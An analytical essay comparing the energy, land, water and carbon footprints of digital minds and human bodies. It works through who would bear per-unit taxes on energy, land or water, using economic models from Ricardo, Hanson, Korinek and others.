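A digital mind can more easily use less energy if it isn't copied from a brain. A report for Coefficient Giving considers four ways to estimate how much computing such an AI would need. One is to estimate the computing required to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do the same tasks. Another is to start with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scale up. Sandberg argues that AI could work with high-level representations instead of simulating billions of neural firings. A computer sorts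 a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. The same reasoning also allows for an AI that is less efficient than a brain, and the continuous thinker above, at up to 350 watts, might be one.

### Running slower or faster

Slowing an emulation down reduces the energy it uses per calendar year, but not the energy it uses per year that it experiences. To run on 100 watts with JUPITER's hardware, a spiking-level emulation would have to be 160,000 times slower than a brain, experiencing one second every 44 hours. Each year it experienced would still take 139 million kilowatt-hours, compared with 876 kilowatt-hours for a year in a body.

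Running a digital mind faster increases its energy use per calendar year. Suppose hardware had improved enough to run a mind at human pace on 100 watts. Hanson's typical emulation, at a thousand times human pace, would draw 100 kilowatts. It would use as much energy as a body per subjective year, but a thousand times as much per calendar year. Governments tax by the calendar year, so this emulation would owe as much energy tax as a thousand bodies.

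### The carbon footprint of a page

People often cite *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) as proof that machines use less than humans. The paper divides an American's annual emissions, 15 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, evenly across every hour of the year, which gives 1.7 kilograms an hour. It assumes that authors write about 300 words an hour, a pace taken from a magazine article about Mark Twain. A 250-word page then takes 0.8 hours and accounts for 1,400 grams. For a writer in India, at 1.9 tonnes a year, the figure is 180 grams.

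"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" estimates that ChatGPT emits 2.2 grams of CO2 equivalent per query. Running the query accounts for 0.38 grams, a figure taken from an informal online estimate. Training accounts for the other 1.84 grams, assuming it emits 552 tonnes a month and the model answers 10 million queries a day. The estimate for BLOOM, an open model, is 1.6 grams per query. The paper concludes that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of writing, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

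The printed inputs give smaller ratios for writing. 1,400 divided by 2.2 is about 640, and 180 divided by 2.2 is about 80. The published ratios fit if each query produces 1.6 or 1.7 pages.

Tomlinson and colleagues also calculate that the minute an American spends typing the prompt, plus four seconds of waiting, has a footprint of 30 grams, about 15 times the AI's. By this method, a person who sits in a chair for an hour doing nothing causes 1.7 kilograms of emissions. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* repeats the 1,500 figure to illustrate that generative AI is more efficient than a human, without mentioning where the human number comes from.

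Stefan Pauliuk objected to the study's method in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression* (LCA is life-cycle assessment, the standard way to add up a product's environmental effects). A person's annual emissions include holiday travel, home heating and public services, which do not go into writing a page. Pauliuk would count the writer's food and the office space actually used. On the machine side, the study left out or poorly documented memory, network switches, cooling and buildings. A person may also try several queries before getting a usable page. Pauliuk still expects AI to have a smaller footprint per page.

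When AI writes the page, the writer spends the hour on something else and still emits her 1.7 kilograms. Total emissions fall only if people consume less or there are fewer of them. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the time AI frees up might lead to new environmental harm, but they leave this out of the ratios.

### Where to draw the boundary

*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) redoes the comparison but counts less of each person's footprint. For energy it includes only the electricity a person uses at home, and for carbon only emissions from generating electricity. A person takes 1.67 hours to write a 500-word page, during which an American's home uses 0.85 kilowatt-hours per resident. Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized open model, uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours to write the same page. Across energy,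 carbon, water and cost, the human figure was 40 to 150 times the model's for an American and 3.4 to 16 times for an Indian. For a much smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, the American range was 1,200 to 4,400 times.

When Ren and colleagues counted all the energy the American economy uses, the energy ratio rose from 44 to about 860. Bahi's more recent figure for a longer chat answer, 2.3 watt-hours, would raise the narrower ratio to about 370. The choice of which energy to count and the date of the measurement each changed the ratio roughly as much as anything about writing did.

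They defend counting a share of the emissions from a worker's whole life, arguing that an employer effectively rents a portion of that life and pays a salary that supports all of it. This is a reasonable way to divide up past emissions, but a poor guide to the emissions a company saves by using AI, because the dismissed worker still has a home to heat. By the same argument, if the salary pays for the whole week, 40 working hours should carry the emissions of all 168, and the human figure would rise another fourfold.

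Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, counted only office-related emissions, assigning each worker 3.5 kilograms of CO2 equivalent a day for commuting, heating, ventilation, air conditioning and equipment. They found that processing 100,000 invoices a year with AI checked by people, instead of by hand, cut emissions from 17.7 to 5.4 tonnes. Almost all of the saving comes from cutting the staff from 23 to 7. Under their assumptions, the AI emits about 45 kilograms a year. The 16 people who no longer work there would stop commuting to that office, but they would still need a heated place to spend the day, which the study doesn't count.

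Putting these boundaries on the same 250-word page shows how much depends on them:

| What counts as the human's share | Grams of CO2 equivalent | Multiple of the AI's 2.2 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Only what changes if she doesn't write | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| A laptop for 0.8 hours | 27 | 12 |
| A share of a whole life in India | 180 | 80 |
| A share of the office and commute | 365 | 170 |
| A share of a whole life in the United States | 1,400 | 640 |

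*Laptop and whole-life figures: Tomlinson and colleagues. Office: Gosmar and Zenezini, assuming an eight-hour day. The first row is an estimate that ignores the laptop.*

The estimate for a machine also depends on what is counted, but less so. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Its estimated emissions are 13.4 tonnes based on the money spent and 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes based on the provider's own energy data, about a fourfold range. Training makes up 32 to 56 percent of a model's footprint, depending on how many tokens the model produces over its lifetime, which no leading developer discloses. Including training would multiply the footprint of running a model by about 1.5 to 2.3. Ren and colleagues doubled the carbon and water figures for running the model to account for making the hardware.

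None of these studies applies the same rule to people and machines. Tomlinson and colleagues leave out the engineers who built the AI because they also leave out the writer's parents, but the share of a person's whole life that they count still includes schools and hospitals. The equivalent for a machine would include the developer's offices, the engineers' homes and the chip factories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pointed out that humans take energy to train too. Feeding a child for 20 years at 100 watts takes 17,500 kilowatt-hours. Training GPT-3 took 1.29 million, as much as feeding about 73 children for that long, but millions of people can use the same trained model, whereas each child has to be raised separately.

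### Land, water and materials

Biological bodies compare best with digital minds on energy use. A solar farm that averages 10 watts per square metre could run a 100-watt digital mind on 10 square metres. The plainest crop diet takes about 1,000 square metres, which could instead power a mind that draws 10 kilowatts. The average person's 0.59 hectares of farmland could power one that draws 59 kilowatts. A spiking-level emulation would need hardware about 1,600 times as efficient as JUPITER to match the land use of a person on the plainest diet, and about 160,000 times as efficient to match the body's own energy use.

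Water use follows a similar pattern. Google's data centres evaporate about 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, and Ren and colleagues estimate that generating American electricity uses another 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, a 100-watt digital mind would use about 4 cubic metres a year, compared with some 750 for a person's food, most of it rain. Carbon emissions depend on how the electricity is generated. At 0.38 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the figure Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki use for JUPITER, a machine drawing a steady 2 kilowatts emits 6.7 tonnes a year, about the same as the average person. On clean power, the machine's emissions fall almost to those from making its hardware, while the person still emits more than a tonne, mostly through food.

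Biological bodies have an advantage over machines in the materials they use. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points out that humans consist of easily available elements that move in fairly closed cycles, while most machines use non-renewable materials in declining supply. A dead body returns its carbon and nitrogen to the soil and air, but the gallium and tantalum in a discarded chip mostly end up scattered in waste. Bodies also depend on mining, though, because the phosphorus in people's food comes largely from mined rock. Pueyo adds that advanced technology could use energy to recover scattered minerals, so a shortage of materials might lead to higher energy use.

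In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Ulrich lists what emulated people would need: electricity, materials for hardware, and moderate temperature and pressure. They could do without food, water and breathable air. This is the advocates' version of the premise, and it is right about the kinds of resources but gives no amounts. Based on figures in Tomlinson and colleagues, making an Nvidia A100 chip emits about 150 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. If an operator replaces the chip every 18 months, that is 100 kilograms a year, compared with about 1,300 for the electricity to run it at its full 400 watts on JUPITER's grid. A tax on mined metals or electronic waste would fall mostly on machines, but it would have to be steep to matter as much as an energy tax.

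### When the premise holds

A digital mind uses less energy than a person when

b × s × C / η < F

C is the number of operations per second a digital mind needs to run at human pace, s is its speed relative to a human, and η is the number of operations its chips do per joule. The factor b accounts for whatever else the boundary includes, such as cooling, idle machines and training. F is the person's footprint in watts.

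The A100 does 1.25 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 400 watts, so η is about 3 × 10^12 operations per joule. Google's measurements put b at about 1.7, excluding training. A mind running at human pace would therefore use less power than a body's 100 watts only if C were below roughly 2 × 10^14 operations a second. To use less than the average person's 2,310-watt share of the economy's energy use, C would have to be below about 4 × 10^15. The A100 dates from 2020 and newer chips do better, but real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. The roadmap's coarsest useful model, at 10^15 operations a second, would use more power than a body but less than the average person's share. A spiking-level emulation would use about 240 times that share and about 5,500 times as much as a body.

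Virtual friends and game characters, which Shiller expects to make up most digital minds, already use less energy than a human body. A virtual friend uses 0.7 watts, less than a hundredth of a body's 100 watts. A hard-working agent uses close to 100 watts, which is far below a person's share of the economy's energy use. Emulations would use more than a person on every measure of energy today, unless a coarse model turns out to be enough. Very fast minds of any kind would take longer to fall below a person's use.

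For a tax, F is whatever the law measures, which may have little to do with what a body needs. The retired woman's house and garden use 1,370 watts, so a tax on energy would charge her about 2,000 times as much as one virtual friend. If the voters were spiking-level emulations on JUPITER's hardware, each would pay more than 11,000 times as much as she would, and so would have a strong reason to vote against the tax.

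## Who would bear a tax on each unit of energy, land or water?

The burden of a per-unit tax is the share of a taxpayer's income that it takes:

burden = t × q / y

Here t is the tax per unit, q is the number of units the taxpayer uses in a year, and y is their annual income. Suppose t is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A person who uses 2,000 watts, somewhat less than the world average, consumes 17,520 kilowatt-hours a year and pays $876. A digital mind that uses 20 watts consumes 175 kilowatt-hours and pays $8.76. If each has an income of $20,000, the tax takes 4.4 percent of the person's income and 0.04 percent of the digital mind's.

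The 20 watts is an assumption, and is about what a human brain uses. A virtual friend uses less than a watt today, while an emulation on current hardware would use far more. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes hypothetical hardware so efficient that an emulation with a robot body 7 millimetres tall could think 260 times as fast as a person on about 16 watts. At 200 watts instead of 20, the digital mind would pay ten times as much tax, still a tenth of what the person pays.

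Income matters as much as energy use. Suppose the digital mind earns only the $17.52 a year it costs to run, half of it for electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and half for hardware. It still owes $8.76 in tax, or half its income. If the person's income stays at $20,000, the digital mind pays a smaller share of its income than the person does when it earns more than $200 a year, and a larger share when it earns less.

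### What "falls heavily on people" could mean

A critic of the tax might mean that each person pays more than each digital mind. In the example, each person pays 100 times as much, whatever anyone earns. With 100 digital minds for every person, though, the two groups would pay the same total.

The critic might instead mean that the tax takes a larger share of people's incomes than of digital minds' incomes. That holds only if digital minds have money to spare. Those with property, or with wages well above their running costs, would barely notice the tax, but those that can only just cover their running costs would suffer more from it than almost anyone.

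The complaint might instead be about how many lives the same money can sustain. The tax raises the cost of running the digital mind from $17.52 to $26.28 a year, so a budget that ran 1,000 of them now runs 667. A body that lives on food grown from electricity needs about 700 watts, so the tax adds $307 a year to its cost. If a plain human life costs $5,000 a year before the tax, a budget that supported 1,000 people now supports 942. The tax adds more to the cost of each human life, but the number of digital lives falls further because electricity is half the cost of a digital life and a small part of the cost of a human one.

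A digital majority with only enough income to cover its running costs would have good reason to vote against an energy tax. The worry that digital voters would support one holds only if they use little energy and have comfortable incomes, or if they expect to receive the revenue.

### Wages that rise with the tax

Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who hands over the money. Incidence depends on how wages, prices and rents respond to the tax.

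The wages of digital minds would adjust through copying. Hanson argued in 1994 that an emulation working as a contract lawyer would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Copies would multiply and push the wage down towards that minimum, even if only a few lawyers reasoned this way, because their copies could fill the profession. Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

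*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labour would become scarce. Once machines can do all the work, the lower limit on wages depends on what a machine needs to run. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls the Malthusian model, in which population grows until wages reach subsistence, a "colossal failure" for biological humans, but thinks it would apply to minds that companies can copy like software.

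An energy tax raises the lowest wage at which a digital mind can keep running. Ricardo made the equivalent argument about labourers in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817. A tax on corn makes bread more expensive, and labourers who earn barely enough to live cannot absorb the increase, so wages have to rise at the expense of profits. A critic named Buchanan objected that a worker who has already received the going wage has no way to pass his taxes on to his employer. Ricardo replied that wages must rise for the same reason that the price of hats must rise to cover a tax on them. Hatters would otherwise make too few hats, and families could not otherwise raise enough workers.

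Ricardo also considered whether labourers would suffer before wages caught up with a tax. He thought the delay would not be long, but admitted that the number of workers cannot change much in a year or two. The number of digital minds could change in a day, since an operator who cannot cover the electricity bill can pause some copies.

The next calculation, which neither Hanson nor Ricardo made, combines their arguments using invented figures. In it, a million digital minds work on a fixed area of land. Their operators can buy any amount of electricity and hardware at a constant price, and add copies until one more would earn only its running cost. Output grows with the square root of the number of workers, so half of it goes to wages and half to landowners as rent.

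| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $17.52 | $26.28 |
| Digital minds at work | 1,000,000 | 444,000 |
| Total wages | $17.5 million | $11.7 million |
| Total rent | $17.5 million | $11.7 million |
| Tax revenue | 0 | $3.9 million |

The wage has to rise by half to cover the tax, and with this kind of output that happens only when the workforce shrinks to 44 percent of its former size. The remaining minds are as well off as before. Whether the other 556,000 have lost anything depends on whether operators switched them off or never made them. Landowners lose $5.8 million, or $1.50 for every dollar the government collects, because the land produces less.

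Adam Smith argued that landlords end up paying much of a tax on wages. Ricardo disagreed, partly because the worst land in use paid no rent, so farmers there had no rent from which to deduct the tax. The example's result is closer to Smith's view because land is the only thing in fixed supply and all of it earns rent. The digital minds' customers would bear part of the cost through higher prices if those customers had few alternatives.

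Landowners would thus lose rent because of the tax on digital minds' electricity, on top of the $876 each of them would pay directly. People who hire digital minds would also pay twice, once directly and again through higher wages. Ricardo pointed out that a tax on necessities often costs people more than their own consumption would suggest, partly because employers have to cover the tax on what their workers consume. A person with 30 digital assistants paid at running cost would owe an extra $263 a year in wages.

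The rise in wages would offset almost none of a human worker's tax. If a person and a digital mind do the same job equally well, competition raises the wage for both by $8.76, which covers all of the digital mind's tax and 1 percent of the person's. Retired people receive no wage, so they get no offset.

### Whose electricity the law taxes

The tax discussed so far applies to every kilowatt-hour. Standard economic advice is that a government that mainly wants to raise money should exempt what firms use in production. Korinek and Lockwood apply this rule to AI for the period when people are still the main consumers. They would tax AI-generated text, robot services and digital services when a consumer buys them, and generally leave the computers and robots that firms use in production untaxed.

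Under that rule, the electricity used by a digital mind that works for a firm is an input, like the electricity for a bakery's ovens, and the firm pays no tax on it. The electricity a person uses at home is consumption, so the person still pays $876. If a court recognised the digital mind as a person, its electricity would become more like food, and it would owe $8.76. The legal classification of a kilowatt-hour can therefore decide who pays the tax, even at the same rate.

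Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI systems' capital instead once those systems absorb much of what the economy produces. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. The model gives no weight to the AI's own welfare. The argument for exempting inputs does not apply to a corrective tax, because a power station's smoke does the same harm whoever uses the electricity.

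### A minimum the body cannot go below

The $876 figure holds only if nobody changes their habits. People would turn down the heating or drive less in response to the tax, but only up to a point. Ricardo thought a 10 percent rise in the price of corn might not reduce consumption at all, because "every man's want is for a definite quantity", so people with enough money would go on buying what they needed.

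A simple way to describe this is a demand function with a fixed minimum:

q = m + k × (y − p × m) / p

Here q is the energy a person buys, m is the minimum their body needs, p is the price including tax, and y is income. The person buys the minimum, then spends a fixed share, k, of their remaining income on more energy. If m is 6,130 kilowatt-hours a year (700 watts) and k is 2.9 percent, someone with an income of $20,000 buys 17,520 kilowatt-hours at 5 cents each, as in the example. The tax doubles the price to 10 cents.

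| Income | Energy bought after the tax (kWh) | Tax paid | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 11,740 | $587 | 2.9% |
| $5,000 | 7,400 | $370 | 7.4% |
| $2,000 | 6,530 | $327 | 16% |
| $1,000 | 6,240 | $312 | 31% |
| $613 | 6,130 | $307 | 50% |

*Illustrative figures, worked out from the demand function above.*

The person with $20,000 cuts their energy use by a third and pays $587 instead of $876, but their house is colder, so they lose more than the payment. The person with $1,000 can cut very little. With an income of $613, a person would spend it all on energy and the tax on it, and with less they could not buy the minimum. The table leaves out rent, clothes and medicine, so real people would reach that limit at a higher income.

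Without a minimum (m = 0), the tax burden would be k × t / p, or 1.4 percent, at every income. A digital mind comes close to this case because it can run more slowly when money is short, although it then gets less thinking done.

### Land and water

A land tax would widen the gap between people and digital minds. At 10 cents per square metre a year, or $1,000 a hectare, the average person would owe $590 a year for 0.59 hectares of farmland. A digital mind running on 20 watts from a solar farm would owe 20 cents for 2 square metres. A water charge of $1 per cubic metre on household meters would cost a person who uses 150 litres a day about $55 a year. The digital mind would owe about 75 cents, including the charge for water that power stations evaporate. If the charge also covered all the water used to produce food, the person would owe several hundred dollars more.

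Farmers would pay a land tax first, and its design would determine how much of it reached food prices. Ricardo argued that a tax in proportion to rent falls wholly on landlords, because the worst land in use sets the price of corn, and that land earns no rent to tax. A fixed tax per acre, however, raises the price. In Ricardo's example, a farm that grows 1,000 quarters (an old measure) of corn pays £100, and the price rises by 2 shillings a quarter to cover the tax. A better farm of the same size grows 2,000 quarters and also pays £100, but collects an extra £200 at the new price. Consumers pay £300 more in total. The government receives £200 of this, and the other £100 goes to the better farm and later to its landlord.

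A per-hectare tax would also favour servers over crops. If a hectare grows 3.5 tonnes of wheat that sells for $250 a tonne, the crop brings in $875, less than the $1,000 tax. The farmer would stop growing wheat unless its price more than doubled. The same hectare under solar panels would produce 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $44,000 at 5 cents each, and the tax would take 2.3 percent of that. The tax would give landowners a strong reason to replace wheat with panels, even if nobody intended it to reduce food production.

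### Giving up the body

A person could escape most of these taxes by uploading, which means having their brain scanned and continuing as an emulation. Hanson expected some people to accept this even if the scan destroyed the original brain. If the emulation ran on 20 watts, the person's energy tax would fall from $876 to $8.76 a year. At a 4 percent return, that saving is worth about $21,700 today, or about $434,000 if the tax were a dollar per kilowatt-hour.

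People could not escape the tax this way on current hardware. An emulation that modelled every neuron's firing would use 139 million kilowatt-hours a year on JUPITER, the efficient supercomputer described earlier, and would owe about $7 million. With better hardware, the pressure to upload would be greatest on people with little money, since someone with a large fortune could pay the tax and keep their body. An upload who kept an income of $20,000 would hardly notice the tax, but one who could sell only their labour would have to compete with copies earning $17.52 a year.

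People disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person or a copy with the same memories. Those who believe it would be a copy would see uploading to avoid the tax as a form of suicide, though official energy statistics would show only a 99 percent reduction in the person's energy use.

### How people could lose out without any tax

Competition for land and energy could do the same harm on its own. In Korinek's model, humans and machines depend on the same scarce resources. Each human needs an amount s_h to subsist, and each machine needs s_m. Either population grows if its members get more than they need and shrinks if they get less.

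Machines enter the economy when they can earn their keep. In Korinek's model, that happens when

(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

where A_m and A_h are the productivity of a machine and a human, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of land and energy. If α is one half and both are equally productive, machines can pay their way once they need less than half of what a person needs. In the running example a digital mind needs a hundredth as much energy as a person, so it passes that test easily if the same ratio holds for everything else they need.

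With those numbers, the equations give very different results depending on ownership. Suppose the land could support a million people without machines. If machines receive only enough to subsist and people receive all the rent, the land supports 25 million people and about 2.5 billion machines. If the machines receive the rent, it supports 10 billion machines and no people, because a human worker would earn about half a percent of what their body needs. Neither case involves a tax. Korinek adds that an economy of machines producing for machines would function perfectly well, so people could not count on being needed as customers.

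The danger could come slowly. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise human wages by making workers more productive. Later they replace workers, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Barnett estimates a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Over the longer period, Barnett expects better technology to stop making up for the scarcity of land and energy. Landowners could then rent their fields to data centres for more than farmers could pay, and food would become expensive. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, also suggests that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour.

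Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. Barnett says people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Caplan reports on Econlib that he and Hanson agreed on a future in which people live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to subsist.

### Separating the effect of prices from the effect of a tax

Competition and taxes can both raise a person's energy bill by $876, but they have different effects on people who own energy supplies. For example, one person might own no energy supply, while another owns a share of a power plant that produces 17,520 kilowatt-hours a year, as much as they use. The price starts at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

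| What changes | Loss to someone who owns no supply | Loss to someone who owns 17,520 kWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Competition doubles the price to 10 cents, with no tax | $876 | 0 |
| A 5-cent tax, when producers can expand output at constant cost | $876 | $876 |
| A 5-cent tax, when the supply of energy is fixed | 0 | $876 |

*Illustrative figures. They assume that nobody changes how much they use and leave out whatever the government does with the revenue.*

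When competition raises the price of electricity, an owner who sells as much as they use pays more and earns the same amount more. A tax raises the owner's bill without raising their earnings. If the supply is fixed, however, the price to users cannot rise, because some of the power would go unsold, so producers bear the whole tax. Such a tax therefore does not change how much anyone produces. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on fixed resources, but they have in mind an economy in which some people own far more than others. If people owned the energy and digital minds controlled the treasury, the same tax would transfer wealth from people to digital minds.

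A tax on digital minds that exempted people could also lower a person's bill. Suppose digital minds have driven the price of electricity up to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour and producers cannot expand the supply. A person who uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours a year then pays $8,760, or 44 percent of a $20,000 income. If every user pays a 5-cent tax, the price before tax falls to 45 cents and the person's bill stays the same. If the law exempts people, and they use only a small part of the electricity, digital minds still pay about 50 cents including the tax, but the person pays about 45 cents, or $7,884 a year. The tax then saves the person $876 at the expense of the owners of power plants. The effect of a tax on people is the difference between their bills with the tax and what they would have paid in the same economy without it, rather than the change from what they pay today.

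The two effects can reinforce each other when people have to sell assets to pay. Suppose the owner in the table has no spare income and covers the $876 tax by selling part of their share of the power plant each year. At a 4 percent return, the whole share is worth $21,900 at the start. Every sale reduces the next year's earnings, so the owner has to sell more each time, and after 18 years nothing is left. From then on, the former owner also bears the full cost of every price rise that competition causes.

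## Would economic efficiency justify a tax that falls on human bodies?

Governments often defend taxes on energy or land as efficient, but the word can mean two things. In the theory of corrective taxes, an efficient charge equals the harm that one more unit does to others. In some moral arguments about digital minds, the efficient use of a resource is the one that produces the most well-being. These definitions can conflict. If the retired woman's 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year come from wind turbines that harm nobody, the corrective tax on them is zero. But the same electricity could run 68 digital minds at 20 watts each, so by the second definition she might be wasting nearly all of it.

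### Taxing the harm itself

A corrective tax works best when it falls directly on whatever causes the damage. CORE Econ gives the real case of banana plantations in Guadeloupe and Martinique, which used a toxic pesticide called chlordecone although alternatives existed. A tax on chlordecone would have given growers a reason to change pesticides, whereas a tax on bananas would only have reduced the harvest.

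A flat tax on energy is like the tax on bananas. The UK's Climate Change Levy was one example. Businesses paid it on non-renewable energy, but the rate did not depend on each fuel's carbon content, according to slides from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (2010), a British research group. The European Union once planned a carbon tax with the same flaw. Newbery (2005) recounts in *Why Tax Energy?* that a political compromise would have put half of the tax on carbon and half on energy.

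### Carbon

A carbon tax should charge every source the same rate per tonne, but economists disagree about what that rate should be. Newbery cites a 2001 survey whose estimates ran from about $2.50 to $55 per tonne of CO2, and many recent estimates are above $100. At $200 per tonne, the average person would owe $1,324 a year for 6.62 tonnes. A 20-watt digital mind on a fairly typical grid causes about 67 kilograms of emissions a year and would owe $13. For now, a fully corrective carbon tax would charge a person about a hundred times as much as such a mind.

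Clean power would remove most of that bill. The person would still cause a little over a tonne of emissions, mostly through food and none through breathing, and would owe a little over $200. Corrective tax theory supports this remaining charge, with no exception for people's need to eat. But a finance ministry that relied on the $1,324 would lose about five-sixths of it, and the theory gives no reason to raise the rate to make up the difference.

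The theory also doesn't require the treasury to keep the money. CORE Econ describes another version of the policy, in which the plantations instead pay the fishermen whose catch they have poisoned. The plantations face the same incentive either way. Heatwaves and failed harvests probably hurt bodies more than servers, so under a compensation rule people would receive much of what digital minds paid for their emissions.

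### Energy and waste heat

Without some harm or other market failure, standard theory recommends no special tax on energy, only the value added tax that applies to other final purchases. Newbery lists four reasons for going further:

- A large importing country can push down the price that foreign oil producers receive.
- Burning fuel causes pollution.
- Fuel taxes can stand in for road charges.
- An energy tax might make the rest of the tax system fairer or less wasteful.

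A tax based on the first reason for taxing energy would only move money between countries, and the third reason is about vehicles. The fourth is weak for household energy because poor people spend a larger share of their money on it. In 2000–01 the poorest fifth of British households spent 6.1 percent of their budgets on gas and electricity, while the richest fifth spent 1.9 percent. The remaining reason is pollution, but actual energy taxes have had little to do with carbon damage. A carbon charge at the high end of Newbery's preferred estimates would have equalled 4 percent of the average EU tax on petrol in 2001.

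Even if all power were clean, one harm would remain, because nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate that this heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the planet's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use grew by about 1 percent a year, waste heat could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

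A corrective tax on this heat would be tiny today. By the UN climate panel's standard conversion, a tonne of carbon dioxide traps about 400,000 kilowatt-hours of heat in the century after its release. If the tonne causes $200 of damage, each kilowatt-hour of heat causes about a twentieth of a cent of damage. A person who uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours a year would owe about $9, compared with $876 under the 5-cent tax in the earlier example. The estimate is rough because it treats all heat alike. Wind and hydroelectric power may add no direct heat, while solar panels add some because they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

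The tax rate would have to rise with total waste heat. Eight billion people at today's average energy use cannot warm the planet much through waste heat, but trillions of digital minds could. If energy use grew 1 percent a year, waste heat would match today's greenhouse effect in about 420 years. In an economy like Hanson's, which doubles every month, it would take about six months if energy use kept pace. A corrective tax charges every user for the harm of one more unit, regardless of who caused the problem. If a unit of heat came to do a hundred times as much damage as it does now, the tax would reach 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and people would owe the full $876 for a problem they had barely contributed to. This would be the hardest corrective tax on bodies to escape, because clean power would reduce it but not eliminate it.

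### Water

Water use does harm only where water is scarce, and there the market price may already cover that harm. Suppose a river can safely supply 100 million cubic metres a year, and farms, towns and data centres bid for it until the price settles at 40 cents per cubic metre. A household that buys a cubic metre pays what the next bidder would have paid. An extra tax for scarcity would charge the household twice for the same thing.

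Most water is not sold this way. People who pump from a shared aquifer lower the water table for one another, often without paying for it. A charge equal to that harm would be efficient, but it would differ from place to place and fall in wet years.

The charge should also apply only to water that does not come back. Sewers return most household water to rivers after treatment, so a person who uses 150 litres a day may permanently remove only about a tenth of it, or 5 cubic metres a year. A 100-watt digital mind causes about 4 cubic metres a year to evaporate. Growing a person's food takes far more water, but most of it is rain, which farmers already pay for through the price of land because well-watered fields cost more. Farmers who pump irrigation water should pay for any harm that its price leaves out.

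### Land

Anyone who uses land keeps others off it, but the user normally bears that cost already. If a data centre offers the retired woman $12,000 a year for her garden and she refuses, keeping the garden costs her that $12,000. The offer is so high because of the minds the data centre could house, so a tax for keeping them out would count them twice.

She does not automatically pay for ecological harm such as lost habitat or flooding. That harm depends on what covers the ground, so a uniform rate per hectare would tax a meadow as much as a car park. Her garden may well do less of this harm than a server hall on the same plot.

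A tax on the value of unimproved land does not distort anyone's choices, but that alone does not settle how high it should be. Korinek and Lockwood show that when there is a limit on how much a consumption tax can raise, the best tax on things in fixed supply satisfies

Cov(u′(c), f) = 0

Here f is how much of the fixed resource someone owns, c is their consumption, and u′(c) is the benefit they would get from one more dollar. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when the people who own the most would benefit least from another dollar. The government should keep raising the tax until that pattern disappears. But if the landowners are mostly retired people with nothing else to live on, and most digital minds are financially comfortable and own no land, the covariance is positive before any tax. The same formula would then imply a low tax or even a payment to landowners.

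Korinek and Lockwood also say that taxes on harm and on fixed resources can raise only limited revenue in today's economy. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income, and it can be hard to separate the value of land from the value of what its owners have built on it. To fund most of its budget, a government today would have to tax far more than harm and rent.

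### When the tax exceeds the harm

Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents to supply and does 1 cent of harm. The retired woman would pay up to 9 cents for one more to warm her bathroom. With a 1-cent tax, she buys it for 6 cents and society gains 3 cents. With a 5-cent tax, it would cost her 10 cents, so she doesn't buy it, the treasury collects nothing, and the 3-cent gain is lost.

Newbery notes that for small taxes, this waste grows roughly with the square of the rate. Under the demand function in the earlier example, if the harm is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a tax 1 cent above the harm wastes about $7 a year for someone with an income of $20,000. The waste is about $22 if the tax is 2 cents above the harm, and about $64 if it is 4 cents above.

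Calling a tax environmental does not reduce this cost. Page and Zhang (2003) show that if the government uses the corrective part of an environmental tax to compensate for the damage, the rest distorts the economy in the same way as a proportional tax on wages. Fullerton and two co-authors conclude that environmental taxes need to be justified mainly by how cheaply they achieve environmental goals. Since governments already tax wages and other activities, the best tax on pollution is often a little below the full cost of the harm it causes.

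This argument is weakest for the most basic needs. A tax creates waste when it makes people give up purchases, and people do not give up the energy that keeps them alive. In the earlier example, a person with $1,000 a year pays $312 under the 5-cent tax and can barely cut back, so the tax wastes only a few dollars. Measured in money, nearly all of the person's loss is a transfer to the treasury.

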